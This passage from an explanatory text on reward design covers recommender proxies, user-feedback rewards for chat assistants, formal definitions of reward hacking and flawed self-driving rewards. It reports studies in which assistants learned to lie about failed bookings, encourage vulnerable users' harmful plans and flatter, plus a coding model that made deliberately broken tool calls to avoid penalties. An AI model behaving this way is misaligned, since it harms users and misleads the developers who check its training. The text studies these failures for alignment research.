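How much harm this does depends on how low the ignored attribute can fall. Under the second theorem, the person can end up arbitrarily badly off if two conditions hold. First, any sufficiently large change to the world must be either impossible or bad for the person, which is typically true when each further gain in an attribute is worth less or takes more resources than the last. Second, at least one ignored attribute must be able to fall far enough.

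The paper illustrates this with a recommender that has four attributes, but two are enough. Let E be how engaging a feed is and W its users' well-being, and suppose the feed's true value is 10E + W. There are 100 units of resources. Reaching a level of E takes E² units, because each extra point is harder to get than the last, while each point of W takes one unit. If the feed uses all its resources, W = 100 − E². A designer who rewards only E gets this sequence:

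| E | W | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96 | 116 |
| 5 | 75 | 125 |
| 8 | 36 | 116 |
| 10 | 0 | 100 |
| 12 | −44 | 76 |
| 20 | −300 | −100 |

More engagement improves the feed up to E = 5 and makes it worse after that, although the reward keeps rising. If well-being can't fall below 0, the system stops at a true value of 100, which is worse than where it started. If well-being can fall to −300, the true value ends at −100.

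In this example, giving well-being too little weight does much less damage than leaving it out. With a reward of 10E + 0.5W, the system stops at E = 10 and W = 0, even if well-being could go lower. When the weight on W is 0.8, it stops at a true value of about 123, close to the best possible.

Real recommenders don't meet all of the theorem's assumptions. They have a limited supply of videos and optimize imperfectly. People who feel bad enough may also leave, which would reduce engagement, whereas the model assumes that lowering well-being always frees resources for engagement. Meta's report that satisfaction and engagement rose together suggests that its feed still had room to improve both. The theorem describes the eventual result of unlimited optimization but gives no estimate of how soon a platform would reach it.

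Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. The first is to forbid the system to change the ignored attributes, so that any gain in reward is a real gain. This is hard when nobody has listed those attributes. The second is to keep updating the reward so that it covers whatever currently adds the most value per unit of resources. At E = 2, the next unit adds about 2.5 points of value if spent on engagement and 1 point if spent on well-being, so rewarding engagement alone is fine for a while. At E = 5, both add 1 point, and the designer should stop or change the reward. The second remedy works if the system wastes no resources and changes slowly enough for people to react. It also requires somebody to measure well-being, and the tool many platforms have for this is a survey.

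### Are survey answers a good proxy?

The people who answer a survey may differ from those who don't. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the video platform Kuaishou shows a questionnaire on about 0.5% of views and that users click on fewer than 2% of those questionnaires, which gives fewer than one answer per 10,000 views.

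A common correction gives more weight to answers from people who rarely respond. Suppose a platform surveys 1,000 regular users, of whom 80% are satisfied and 10% answer, and 1,000 occasional users, of whom 40% are satisfied and 1% answer. It gets 110 answers, 84 of them favourable, and concludes that 76% of users are satisfied. If each regular user's answer counts 10 times and each occasional user's answer counts 100 times, the estimate drops to the correct 60%.

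TikTok's system works this way, using a model to predict each user's chance of answering. Yu and colleagues say that one of the model's most important inputs is how many surveys the person has submitted before. But the weighting corrects only for differences that the model's inputs capture. If dissatisfied occasional users are less likely to answer than satisfied ones, the weighted estimate will still be too high. People who have already left the app don't get a survey.

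The timing of the survey also determines whose experience it measures. Kuaishou surveys people only after they have watched at least 7 seconds or half of a video, so it gets no responses from those who disliked a video enough to leave in the first 3 seconds. In *Retentive Relevance*, Meta researchers Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues instead asked at random, including about videos that people had skipped.

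The same study shows that the wording of the question matters. It compared three questions in 18 countries, each with about 59,000 to 76,000 answers: whether a video matched the user's interests, whether it was worth their time, and how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it. Answers about returning correlated at 0.63 with answers about time well spent and at 0.58 with answers about interests. Likelihood of returning was more closely related to time well spent for videos about learning or do-it-yourself projects, and to interests for videos about celebrities or fashion. A platform will therefore favour somewhat different videos depending on which question it trains on.

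Bakhshi and colleagues prefer the question about returning because it best predicts whether a user comes back the next day. That makes it a good proxy for retention, but not necessarily for satisfaction. For example, someone who wants to use the app less but expects to fail could truthfully answer "very likely".

Questions about single videos also don't measure what people want from the feed as a whole. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults judged news feeds by their overall balance and diversity rather than post by post. A person might be satisfied with each of 40 videos about the same crime and still dislike spending an evening watching them.

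It is also unclear how well satisfaction in the moment matches later judgment. Chat assistants trained on users' immediate reactions have the same problem. Li and colleagues say that their survey question captures the immediate experience of a video rather than long-term interests or values. To check the answers, they showed that people engaged more than usual with videos they called satisfying and less with videos they called unsatisfying, which suggests that people weren't answering at random. But the survey is meant to catch cases where satisfaction and engagement differ, and agreement between the two can't show that it does.

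A better check would be to ask some of the same people a month later whether they are glad they spent time on those videos. If their answers to "worth your time" predict the later answers better than their answers to "likely to return" do, a platform that cares about satisfaction should train on "worth your time", even if "likely to return" better predicts who opens the app the next day.

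## Chat assistants: training on users' approval

A chat assistant writes every reply itself, whereas a recommender can only choose among videos that other people have made. If the assistant's reward depends on users' approval, training can change its replies in any way that wins approval, whether or not the change helps anyone.

Developers first train the language model behind an assistant to predict text and then improve its replies, often by reinforcement learning. The state is the conversation so far, and the action is the next reply. The reward usually comes from a reward model, a second network trained on paid annotators' judgments to score replies. Users also react to replies with hearts and thumbs, and developers don't have to pay for these reactions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that annotators who follow a company's guidelines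 may not represent what ordinary users want, and describes how Meta trained an assistant on users' heart reactions.

### Predicting hearts

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press on a reply and pick a heart. They give hearts to about 0.1% of replies, mostly in friendly chats, recommendations and personal writing. They often do so to end a conversation warmly. Han and colleagues preferred hearts to thumbs partly because hearts were more closely linked to whether new users came back in their second week. A first-day heart ratio 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8% higher odds of returning, compared with 5% for thumbs-up.

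The reward model, called P[Love], estimates the probability that a reply will get a heart from the user. It was trained on a million examples, each with up to ten turns of conversation, the assistant's reply and a label for whether the user gave it a heart. Hearts are so rare that their share of the examples was raised to 10%. A reply without a heart counts as a negative example, although most people who like a reply presumably don't react. Given one reply with a heart and one without, the model scores the one with a heart higher about 85% of the time.

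The researchers then checked whether P[Love] could predict how users would react to a new version of the assistant. They took ten versions that Meta had not trained directly for hearts and averaged each one's P[Love] score over 10,000 prompts. The averages had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in the rate of heart reactions that Meta had measured in live tests.

However, P[Love] was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones, and many of the replies it scored highest were emotional, encouraging farewells. Han and colleagues concluded that it would probably help only with tone and style, and that Meta should use it to approve new versions only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factuality and safety.

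### What the assistant learned

They next trained three versions of the assistant from the same starting model. The weights on helpfulness and safety were always 0.7 and 0.3, while the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

| Measure | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
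| Average P[Love] score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Hearts in the live test | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe replies to adversarial prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% rise means about 1,280 hearts per million prompts instead of 1,000. The researchers' 95% confidence interval runs from 19% to 37%, and their interval for the moderate version runs from 1% to 19%. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one user can send many.

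The gain is also small in absolute terms. If the heart ratio in the study of returning users is the share of replies that get a heart, the aggressive version raised it by 0.028 percentage points. Even if hearts caused people to return, which the study doesn't show, this increase would raise their odds of returning by only about 0.02%.

Han and colleagues describe the loss in helpfulness as 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. But these percentages mean little because the score's zero point is arbitrary. The preference formula from the section on robots gives a better idea of the size of the loss. If the baseline's reply scores 0.25 points higher, an annotator would prefer it about 56% of the time.

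The most visible change was a more cheerful tone. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and the aggressive version sometimes ended conversations for no reason. When a user typed gibberish several times in a row, it answered each message with a goodbye. In other conversations it overused phrases such as "bye, sending love!"

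In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart. The goodbye did not necessarily cause the heart, since people often give one when a conversation is ending anyway. Even if every extra goodbye had doubled the chance of a heart, the increase in goodbyes from 0.72% to 2.8% of replies would explain only about 2 points of the 28% rise. Most of the rise therefore came from something else, probably the warmer tone.

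Han and colleagues gave each reward its own set of prompts, so the weights work somewhat differently from the trade-off weights in earlier sections. A reply to a prompt in the heart set earned points only for hearts, so a needless goodbye lost no helpfulness points. The researchers suggest counting hearts only when a reply also scores well on helpfulness, much as the recommender in the last section earned nothing for a video below its satisfaction threshold.

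### Discomfort that the assistant should cause

Suppose a man asks the assistant how to get into his ex-girlfriend's email account. The assistant refuses, and he is annoyed and gives no heart. A reward based on hearts therefore acts as a discomfort penalty on the refusal. In most of the earlier cases, it was better to reduce discomfort if that didn't require giving up much else. Here, the assistant has to annoy the man to protect his ex-girlfriend, who isn't in the conversation and can't react to the reply.

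Han and colleagues found that P[Love] sometimes penalised valid refusals. Filtering the relevant examples out of its training data barely helped, so they relied on the safety reward to counteract the bias. That reward covers harmful requests, but it doesn't obviously cover other unwelcome replies, such as telling someone that her business plan won't make money.

It is right to penalize some refusals, because assistants also turn down harmless requests. A missing heart doesn't show whether a refusal was justified, but a trained annotator can try to tell. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Meta project on AI characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, in which annotators marked false refusals as a separate category. Over 15 versions, false refusals in tests on user traffic fell from more than 20% to under 5%.

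### Why a good predictor can fail

P[Love] predicted hearts with a correlation of 0.95, and it remained predictive after training, when the score and the number of hearts rose together. The correlation does not show whether more hearts meant better replies.

Suppose ten versions of an assistant all say goodbye in 0.7% of their replies and differ only in how clear and kind they are. The clearer and kinder versions get more hearts, so hearts look like an excellent measure of quality. But these versions provide no evidence about whether hearts would still measure quality for an assistant that says goodbye in 20% of its replies.

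Training makes such untested behaviour more common if it scores well. At each step, Meta's assistant wrote four replies to a prompt, and the training method selected the highest-scoring one. If 0.72% of replies contain a goodbye, almost 3% of these groups of four contain at least one. If the goodbye always scores highest, almost 3% of the selected replies contain one, about four times the original share. Training on the selected replies then makes goodbyes more common in the next round. A penalty for moving too far from the original model slows this increase.

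### When is a proxy hackable?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned the question of when a proxy is safe into a formal definition. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of policy π under the proxy, and J₂(π) its expected return under the true objective. The pair of rewards is hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

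J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable if switching from some policy π to another policy π′ improves the proxy reward but worsens the true one. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable, even if some switches change one reward and leave the other the same.

We can test hearts against this definition with four imaginary assistants:

| Assistant | Hearts per 1,000 replies | True value per reply |
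|---|---|---|
| Wrong and plain | 1.0 | 0 |
| Right and plain | 1.0 | 10 |
| Right and cheerful | 1.2 | 11 |
| Right, cheerful and always says goodbye | 1.3 | 6 |

Among the first three assistants, hearts are unhackable. A plain answer gets the same number of hearts whether it is right or wrong, but no switch that increases hearts lowers the true value. Adding the fourth assistant makes hearts hackable, because switching to it from "right and cheerful" increases hearts and lowers the true value. So whether a proxy is hackable depends on what the system can do.

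The first three assistants stop being safe if the system can also mix their behaviour. Suppose it gives a wrong, plain answer 90% of the time and a right, cheerful one 10% of the time. It gets 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 1.2 = 1.02 hearts per 1,000 replies, slightly more than the assistant that is always right and plain, but its true value is 1.1 compared with that assistant's 10. Right and wrong plain answers earn equal hearts, so mixing in a few right, cheerful answers is enough to rank the worse assistant higher.

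Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens generally in environments with a finite number of states and actions. If the set of policies includes every small adjustment to some policy, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same return. A language model chooses its words at random, as the theorem allows, but it can't represent every possible policy, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to it. For a finite list of policies, such as the first three assistants without mixing, a useful unhackable proxy always exists.

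In Meta's figures, the aggressive version scored higher than the baseline on hearts but lower on helpfulness. If both measured averages are accurate, hearts and helpfulness are therefore hackable with respect to each other. Annotators' helpfulness scores are also a proxy, so this doesn't prove that users were worse off.

A hackable proxy won't necessarily lead to a bad policy. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of hackability is strict, since it counts reversals that training may never reach. They conclude that developers must limit either the possible policies or how hard they optimise the proxy. Meta limited the optimisation, and Han and colleagues considered the moderate weight of 0.1 a healthy balance.

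Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose a less demanding standard. The proxy need only correlate with the true reward in the situations encountered by a base policy, such as the assistant before reinforcement learning. Reward hacking has occurred if optimising such a proxy produces a policy with less true reward than the base policy.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a developer can guarantee a minimum improvement in the true reward by subtracting a penalty for departing from the base policy. The stronger the correlation, the smaller the penalty can be. Chat assistants usually have such a penalty already, based on a measure called KL divergence, which compares how likely the two policies are to choose each action. The paper recommends comparing how often they reach each combination of state and action, using a different measure, χ² divergence:

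χ² = Σ (new frequency − base frequency)² / base frequency

The division makes the penalty grow sharply when the policy does more of something the base policy rarely did. If we sort replies only by whether they contain a goodbye, raising the share that do from 0.72% to 2.8% gives a χ² of 0.06, and raising it to 20% gives 5.2, or 86 times as much. KL divergence increases only 28-fold between the same two points. In the paper's four realistic test settings, including a language model trained on a learned reward, the χ² version did better than the usual penalty. However, the guarantee requires knowing how well the proxy correlates with the true reward, which a developer who has only hearts doesn't know.

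### Simulated users who reward bad advice

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied whether training on users' reactions could lead to serious harm. They used another language model to simulate those reactions, because experimenting on real people would have been unethical, and trained an assistant on the simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with ordinary safety training that initially behaved well in almost all the situations they tested.

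There were four kinds of conversation:

- In therapy-style talk, the user wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and approved of replies that supported the idea. The assistant learned to encourage it.
- When booking a trip, the user could not see that the booking tool had failed. The assistant learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of the trip.
- In requests for advice, the user was undecided about a harmful step such as trying smoking. The assistant learned to leave out the drawbacks, so more users took the step and then rated the rest of the conversation well.
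- In political conversations, the assistant learned to agree strongly with the user, however extreme the view.

The behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, although training only selected from replies the assistant had itself produced. Larger models from another family, Gemma 2 (up to 27 billion parameters), also became much more harmful.

Few people in real therapy-style conversations would reward such replies, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with a mix of users. Only some were easily influenced, and the others approved of sound advice. Even when only 2% were easily influenced, the assistant learned to identify them from their background descriptions and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The descriptions portrayed these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result held without that hint.

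A small share is enough because an assistant can earn more reward by treating those users differently. Suppose 20 users in 1,000 give harmful encouragement a thumbs-up (+1) and sound advice a thumbs-down (−1), and the other 980 do the reverse. Giving everyone sound advice earns 980 − 20 = 960 points, and giving everyone harmful encouragement earns −960. An assistant that can tell the two groups apart earns 1,000 by giving each group the response it prefers. The extra 40 points come entirely from harming the 20 users, and the reward includes no penalty for that harm.

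To fix this, the designer would have to base the reward on the quality of the advice itself. Giving the 20 users' feedback less weight would not be enough, because at any weight above zero the assistant still gets more reward by treating those users differently.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. First, they mixed standard safety examples into the training data. This had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the data. But it improved the assistant's scores on public tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), which made it look safer than it was. Models trained with users of whom only 2% were easily influenced scored the same on these tests as the original model.

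Second, they used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. Filtering often helped, but none of the four versions they tried was clearly best. In the booking task, the assistant stopped lying about bookings and instead steered users away from making them, for example by questioning whether they wanted to travel in such weather. The filter was worse at detecting this steering. In the therapy and political conversations, it caught most of the harmful replies, but the assistant still learned to produce them from the borderline cases that remained.

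The researchers also had a trained assistant write out its reasoning before replying. It nearly always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, even when that required misreading the situation. Such reasoning doesn't necessarily reflect how a model arrives at its answer, but this result suggests that developers can't rely on reading it to catch the problem.

The researchers chose situations in which they expected trouble, and they call some of the simulated feedback unrealistic. We therefore can't estimate from these experiments how often real training produces such behaviour. The experiments do show that feedback which is right for 98% of users can still teach an assistant to harm the rest.

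### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday the company could see that the model was too eager to please. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

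OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and newer data, and had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. It presents this as an early assessment. Because it doesn't publish the weights, outsiders can't calculate how much the ratings contributed.

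Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the changes could still produce a bad result together. Suppose the main reward favours a candid reply over a flattering one by 1 point, and three changes each shift the balance towards flattery by 0.4 points. The candid reply stays ahead with any one or two of the changes, but all three together put the flattering reply ahead by 0.2 points.

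Before the release, the update did well on standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision. The user trial was also a weak check because it partly measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI had trained the update to improve.

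OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when its metrics look good. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. Long-term satisfaction may be hard to turn into a reward. Han and colleagues warn that slow signals, such as whether a user returns, are much harder to predict from a particular reply than heart reactions are.

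### What developers have done since

In the AI character project, Nie and colleagues gave users' reactions a smaller role. They trained models to predict hearts, thumbs, written feedback and whether a user would continue the conversation within 10 minutes. They found the data noisy even after heavy filtering. They used only the predictions for thumbs-up and continuing, and only to help select training examples. The main reward came from annotators who compared replies.

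Annotators' judgments did not prevent overoptimisation. Before each release, the team measured how often the reward model scored the new version's replies above the previous version's. For version 12, the figure was 70.7% on conversations from users but 43.7% on internal ones. In a live test, people who used the characters were 2.9% less active. The version also used far more emojis than earlier ones. The team now treats a large gap between the two figures as a warning and tries to keep both below 65%. This limit is based largely on one failure among eight public releases, so it may not suit other systems.

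The project's goal was to increase engagement, and seven of the eight public releases did. As with the video feeds in the last section, higher engagement doesn't show that people were better off.

Coding assistants have learned different tricks. Cursor reports two from training its coding model, Composer, on live use. Composer calls tools to do things such as read a file. In one case, Cursor at first discarded training examples with invalid calls, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

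If success earns 1 point and failure loses 1, a task with a 30% chance of success scores 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points on average, while a broken call scores 0 because the example is discarded. Making a broken call is therefore the better choice, just as declining a delivery was the office robot's best choice when the penalty for crowding was too large. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

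Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a question, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made. Meta's assistant, trained on users' heart reactions, had learned to ask fewer questions, but neither reward measured whether a question would have helped.

### Approval now and regret later

The experiments by Williams and colleagues assumed that some people reward replies that are bad for them, and a study of real conversations supports this. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude. They looked for what they call disempowerment potential, which is the potential for a conversation to distort a person's beliefs about reality, replace their own value judgments, or lead to actions that don't reflect their values.

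Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. In some, the assistant confirmed a user's elaborate story of persecution. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a thumbs-up more often than average.

As with surveys, the people who give ratings may not be typical. The study also mostly measured potential harm, because the researchers could rarely see what users did afterwards. Sharma and colleagues note that some people may sincerely want to defer to an assistant. But a reward based on these thumbs ratings would favour the replies in question whatever users' reasons for approving of them.

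An annotator-style reward may not correct for this. The researchers tested a preference model (a reward model trained on comparisons) that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. On artificial prompts, it sometimes gave the higher score to the reply with more disempowerment potential.

In some conversations, the harm became visible when users came back and said they regretted sending messages that Claude had written for them. One said "it wasn't me". These users might well have given the drafts a thumbs-up when they first appeared. A follow-up question, like the one suggested for videos in the last section, could capture the regret if the developer asked it after the user sent the message.

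## Self-driving cars: testing a reward against people's judgments and eliciting one from them

OpenAI discovered the flaw in its GPT-4o update only after releasing it. The maker of a self-driving car can't safely learn about a bad reward that way, but its designers can do much of the checking before training anything. A reward function assigns a return to any trip described in enough detail, so they can calculate how it ranks a crash, a jolting ride and a smooth one, and then ask whether people would rank them the same way.

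Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023), in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, did this with published driving rewards. They collected 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, mostly from leading conferences and journals. They studied ten closely and wrote to the researchers for details missing from nine of them.

### A crash, a parked car and a successful trip

The most revealing test compares three outcomes: the car completes its trip, drives well until it crashes halfway, or never leaves its parking space. Almost anyone would rank staying parked above crashing. Knox and colleagues could make this comparison for nine of the ten reward functions, since the tenth came from a task without collisions. Seven of the nine give the crash a higher return than staying parked.

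Here are three of the nine, with returns that Knox and colleagues calculated without discounting and with some assumptions about speeds and distances:

| Reward | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Successful trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward published with CARLA, a popular driving simulator | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| A reward for driving through a roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| A reward for crossing an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |

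The CARLA reward gives a point for every metre of progress, so a car that crashes halfway along a one-kilometre route has already earned 500 points. The roundabout reward subtracts 10 points for a collision, and a car driving at 5 metres per second earns those points back in a fifth of a second.

The intersection reward, designed by Isele and colleagues in 2018, is one of the two that rank the outcomes correctly. It gives 1 point for reaching the other side, subtracts 10 for a collision and subtracts 0.01 for every step of 0.2 seconds. Knox and colleagues assume that a successful crossing takes 4 seconds, or 20 steps, and that a parked car waits out the 20-second time limit, or 100 steps. The three returns are then

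- success: 1 − 20 × 0.01 = 0.8
- parked: −100 × 0.01 = −1
- crash halfway: −10 − 10 × 0.01 = −10.1

The right order isn't enough, because a real car always has some risk of crashing. The next question is how large that risk can be before staying parked earns more. If p is the probability of success, driving and staying parked earn the same when

0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1

which gives p = 9.1 / 10.9 = 0.83. Any car that succeeds more often than that earns more by driving. At this point, there are about five successful crossings for every crash. Each crossing is about 20 metres long and the crash happens halfway, so the car travels

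(5.06 + 0.5) × 20 = 111 metres

per crash. A car that crashed every 120 metres would therefore earn more than one that stayed parked.

None of the nine rewards sets a stricter standard than the crash rate that Knox and colleagues estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. The strictest breaks even at about one crash per kilometre, which they put at 2,000 times the teenagers' rate, implying that the teenagers drive about 2,000 km per crash. To match even that rate, the intersection reward would have to subtract about 180,000 points for a collision instead of 10.

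These comparisons are rough. The human figures cover police-reported crashes on all kinds of roads, whereas an intersection is one of the most dangerous places to drive. One of the nine rewards also comes from a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. But changing the assumptions makes little difference to the conclusion. The intersection reward would break even at about 260 metres per crash if staying parked earned 0 instead of −1, and at about 145 metres with the original discount factor of 0.99 applied at every step.

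All nine rewards give the highest return to a successful trip, so a car that can drive perfectly gains nothing by doing anything else. A bad result therefore doesn't mean that a car trained on the reward will crash every few hundred metres. The flaw in the reward matters when the car can't drive perfectly, or when it can save time by taking a risk.

Designers also have a practical reason to keep the collision penalty small. An untrained car crashes often, and if the penalty for each crash is very large, the car may learn to stay parked and never improve. The office robot that declined deliveries had the same problem. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a car that can drive reasonably well. Alternatively, designers can start with a small penalty and raise it to its proper value as the car improves, so that the final reward still describes what people want.

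### Six other checks

The crash comparison covers two of the paper's eight checks, on whether the reward ranks outcomes as people do and how much risk it tolerates. These are the other six:

| What to look for | Result |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping: points for a way of driving instead of its outcome | Clearly present in 13 of 19 papers, arguably in 2 more |
| Loopholes: unwanted habits that earn extra reward | One example, a racing car that stayed in the middle of the track |
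| Missing outcomes | At least one missing from all 10 rewards |
| Overlapping terms, such as a collision penalty and a separate charge for repairs | No count |
| Tuning the reward by trial and error | All 8 teams that described their process |
| An incomplete description of the task | 9 of 10 papers |

Knox and colleagues treat the last three as warnings and the others as faults. The prevalence of trial and error led to the later experiment with the Hungry Thirsty world.

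Shaping is the hardest of these to judge, because the same term can be a hint to the learner or a discomfort penalty. One of the ten rewards subtracts a little for every lane change. This is risky as a hint about good driving, since changing lanes may be the best way to get away from an erratic driver. But if passengers dislike lane changes, the penalty belongs in the objective, and someone should ask them how much they mind. None of the eight closely studied papers that used shaping kept it separate from the objective, so a reader can't tell whether a term was meant as a hint or as part of the objective.

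### What the passenger feels

Passenger comfort was one of the outcomes the ten rewards covered badly. None penalized jerk, and the closest any came to penalizing discomfort was subtracting 0.1 points for each step on which the car accelerated or braked. That penalty is the same for any amount of acceleration, so pulling away gently loses as many points as an emergency stop.

The 2024 review of driving rewards mentioned in the first section gives comfort its own category. Designers who include comfort usually measure jerk or hard braking, but these miss some of what makes a ride unpleasant. Knox and colleagues describe a driver who brakes later than the passenger would. For a moment the passenger doesn't know whether the driver has seen the danger, and is frightened even though the car stops safely.

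They consider asking passengers to rate each ride, but note that these ratings are biased and that a survey after every trip would annoy passengers. Another possibility is to record whether passengers use the service again. This has the same weakness as the video platforms' reliance on retention, because someone with no other way of getting home will ride again after a frightening trip.

Even the task reward is hard to define. If a designer rewards the car for the share of the route it completes, a service that always drops people off halfway averages 0.5, the same as one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest. Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second service for their own commutes. A halfway drop-off is also worse for a passenger fetching urgent medicine than for one fetching a snack.

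*An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving*, described in the first section, leaves part of the trade-off to the passenger. The passenger says how the car should drive, and a language model interprets the request as "fast", "comfort" or "stop" and asks for confirmation. The fast mode earns up to 3 points a second for speed, twice as much as the comfort mode, and has no penalty for jerk. Both modes have the same penalties for ignoring red lights and pedestrian crossings, so choosing the fast mode doesn't reduce them.

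The car had no collisions in 25 simulated trips with each mode. In comfort mode it drove only slightly slower, at 4.4 metres per second instead of 4.5, but kept a gap of 6.4 seconds to the car ahead instead of 3.0. Average jerk was low in comfort mode, but the paper reports no figure for the fast mode, so we can't tell how much smoother the ride became. The language model interpreted 32 of 33 test requests correctly and mistook the other, a request to stop, for a request for comfort.

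No passengers took part in these tests, and the numbers in the reward came from trial and error. The comfort reward also seems to fail the crash comparison. Ignoring the terms for following distance, a minute at the speed limit earns 90 points and a collision then subtracts 50, leaving 40, while a car that stands still for no reason loses 10 points every second. Letting passengers choose between modes gives them some influence over comfort, but it doesn't correct faults that all the modes share.

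### A score for agreement

The crash comparison gives a yes or no answer for one pair of trips. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, extend it to a score for reward alignment, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A trajectory is the full record of one trip. A person ranks several trajectories, the designer calculates their returns, and the coefficient compares the two rankings pair by pair:

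σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the person's. The coefficient is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

Suppose a reward gives 1 point per kilometre on a 10-kilometre route. It subtracts 1 point for each minute the car arrives late, 0.5 for each hard braking and 3 for a crash. A passenger ranks five trips from best to worst:

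| Passenger's rank | Trip | Return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Smooth and on time | 10 |
| 2 | Smooth but 3 minutes late | 10 − 3 = 7 |
| 3 | On time with 4 hard brakings | 10 − 2 = 8 |
| 4 | Car stays parked | 0 |
| 5 | Car crashes halfway | 5 − 3 = 2 |

Five trips make ten pairs. The passenger and the reward disagree on two of them, since the reward puts the jerky trip above the late one and the crash above the parked car. There are no ties, so

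σ = (8 − 2) / √(10 × 10) = 0.6

If the designer had left out the penalty for hard braking, the jerky trip would also earn 10 points and tie with the smooth one. P would drop to 7 and X would rise to 1, giving a coefficient of 5 / √(10 × 9) = 0.53. The missing penalty lowers the coefficient only because the passenger ranked a trip with hard braking. For this reason, Muslimani and colleagues advise choosing trajectories with clearly different behaviour.

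The coefficient doesn't measure how serious a disagreement is. Doubling the crash penalty to 6 puts the crash below the parked car. Doubling the penalty for hard braking instead puts the jerky trip below the late one. Either change raises the coefficient to 0.8, though few people would consider them equally important.

With both corrections the score is a perfect 1, but the reward is still dangerous. A successful trip now earns 10 points and a crash −1, so a car that crashes on nine trips out of ten averages

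0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−1) = 0.1

points, more than a parked car. The five trips couldn't reveal this because each had a certain outcome.

The method can handle risk if people also rank gambles. In an example by Muslimani and colleagues, a successful trip earns 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A car that crashes on 10% of its trips averages 4 points per trip, so it has a higher expected reward than the parked car. These four options form six pairs. Someone who would rather leave the car parked disagrees with the reward on one pair and agrees on the other five, so the score is (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67.

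The crash risks that matter in traffic are so small that hardly anyone can reliably sense the difference between one crash in 100,000 trips and one in a million, though most people could judge a 10% chance. It therefore makes sense to set the crash penalty from accident statistics and a public safety standard, and to use passengers' rankings for what they can judge from experience, such as whether a late trip is worse than a jerky one.

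Muslimani and colleagues prove that multiplying all rewards by the same positive number doesn't change the score, and neither does potential-based shaping if the trips start from the same situation. A designer can therefore add this shaping to aid learning without asking people to rank the trips again.

In a study of whether the coefficient helps designers, 11 people with experience in reinforcement learning chose between pairs of rewards for the Hungry Thirsty world. They all saw 12 trajectories ranked by a "domain expert". They made their choices under three conditions: with the rewards alone, with the coefficient for each reward, and with the coefficient plus a plot of where the rankings differed.

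| Condition | Chose the reward that trained better agents | Reported workload (1 to 7) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards alone | 65% | 3.19 | 661 s |
| With coefficient | 93% | 1.96 | 334 s |
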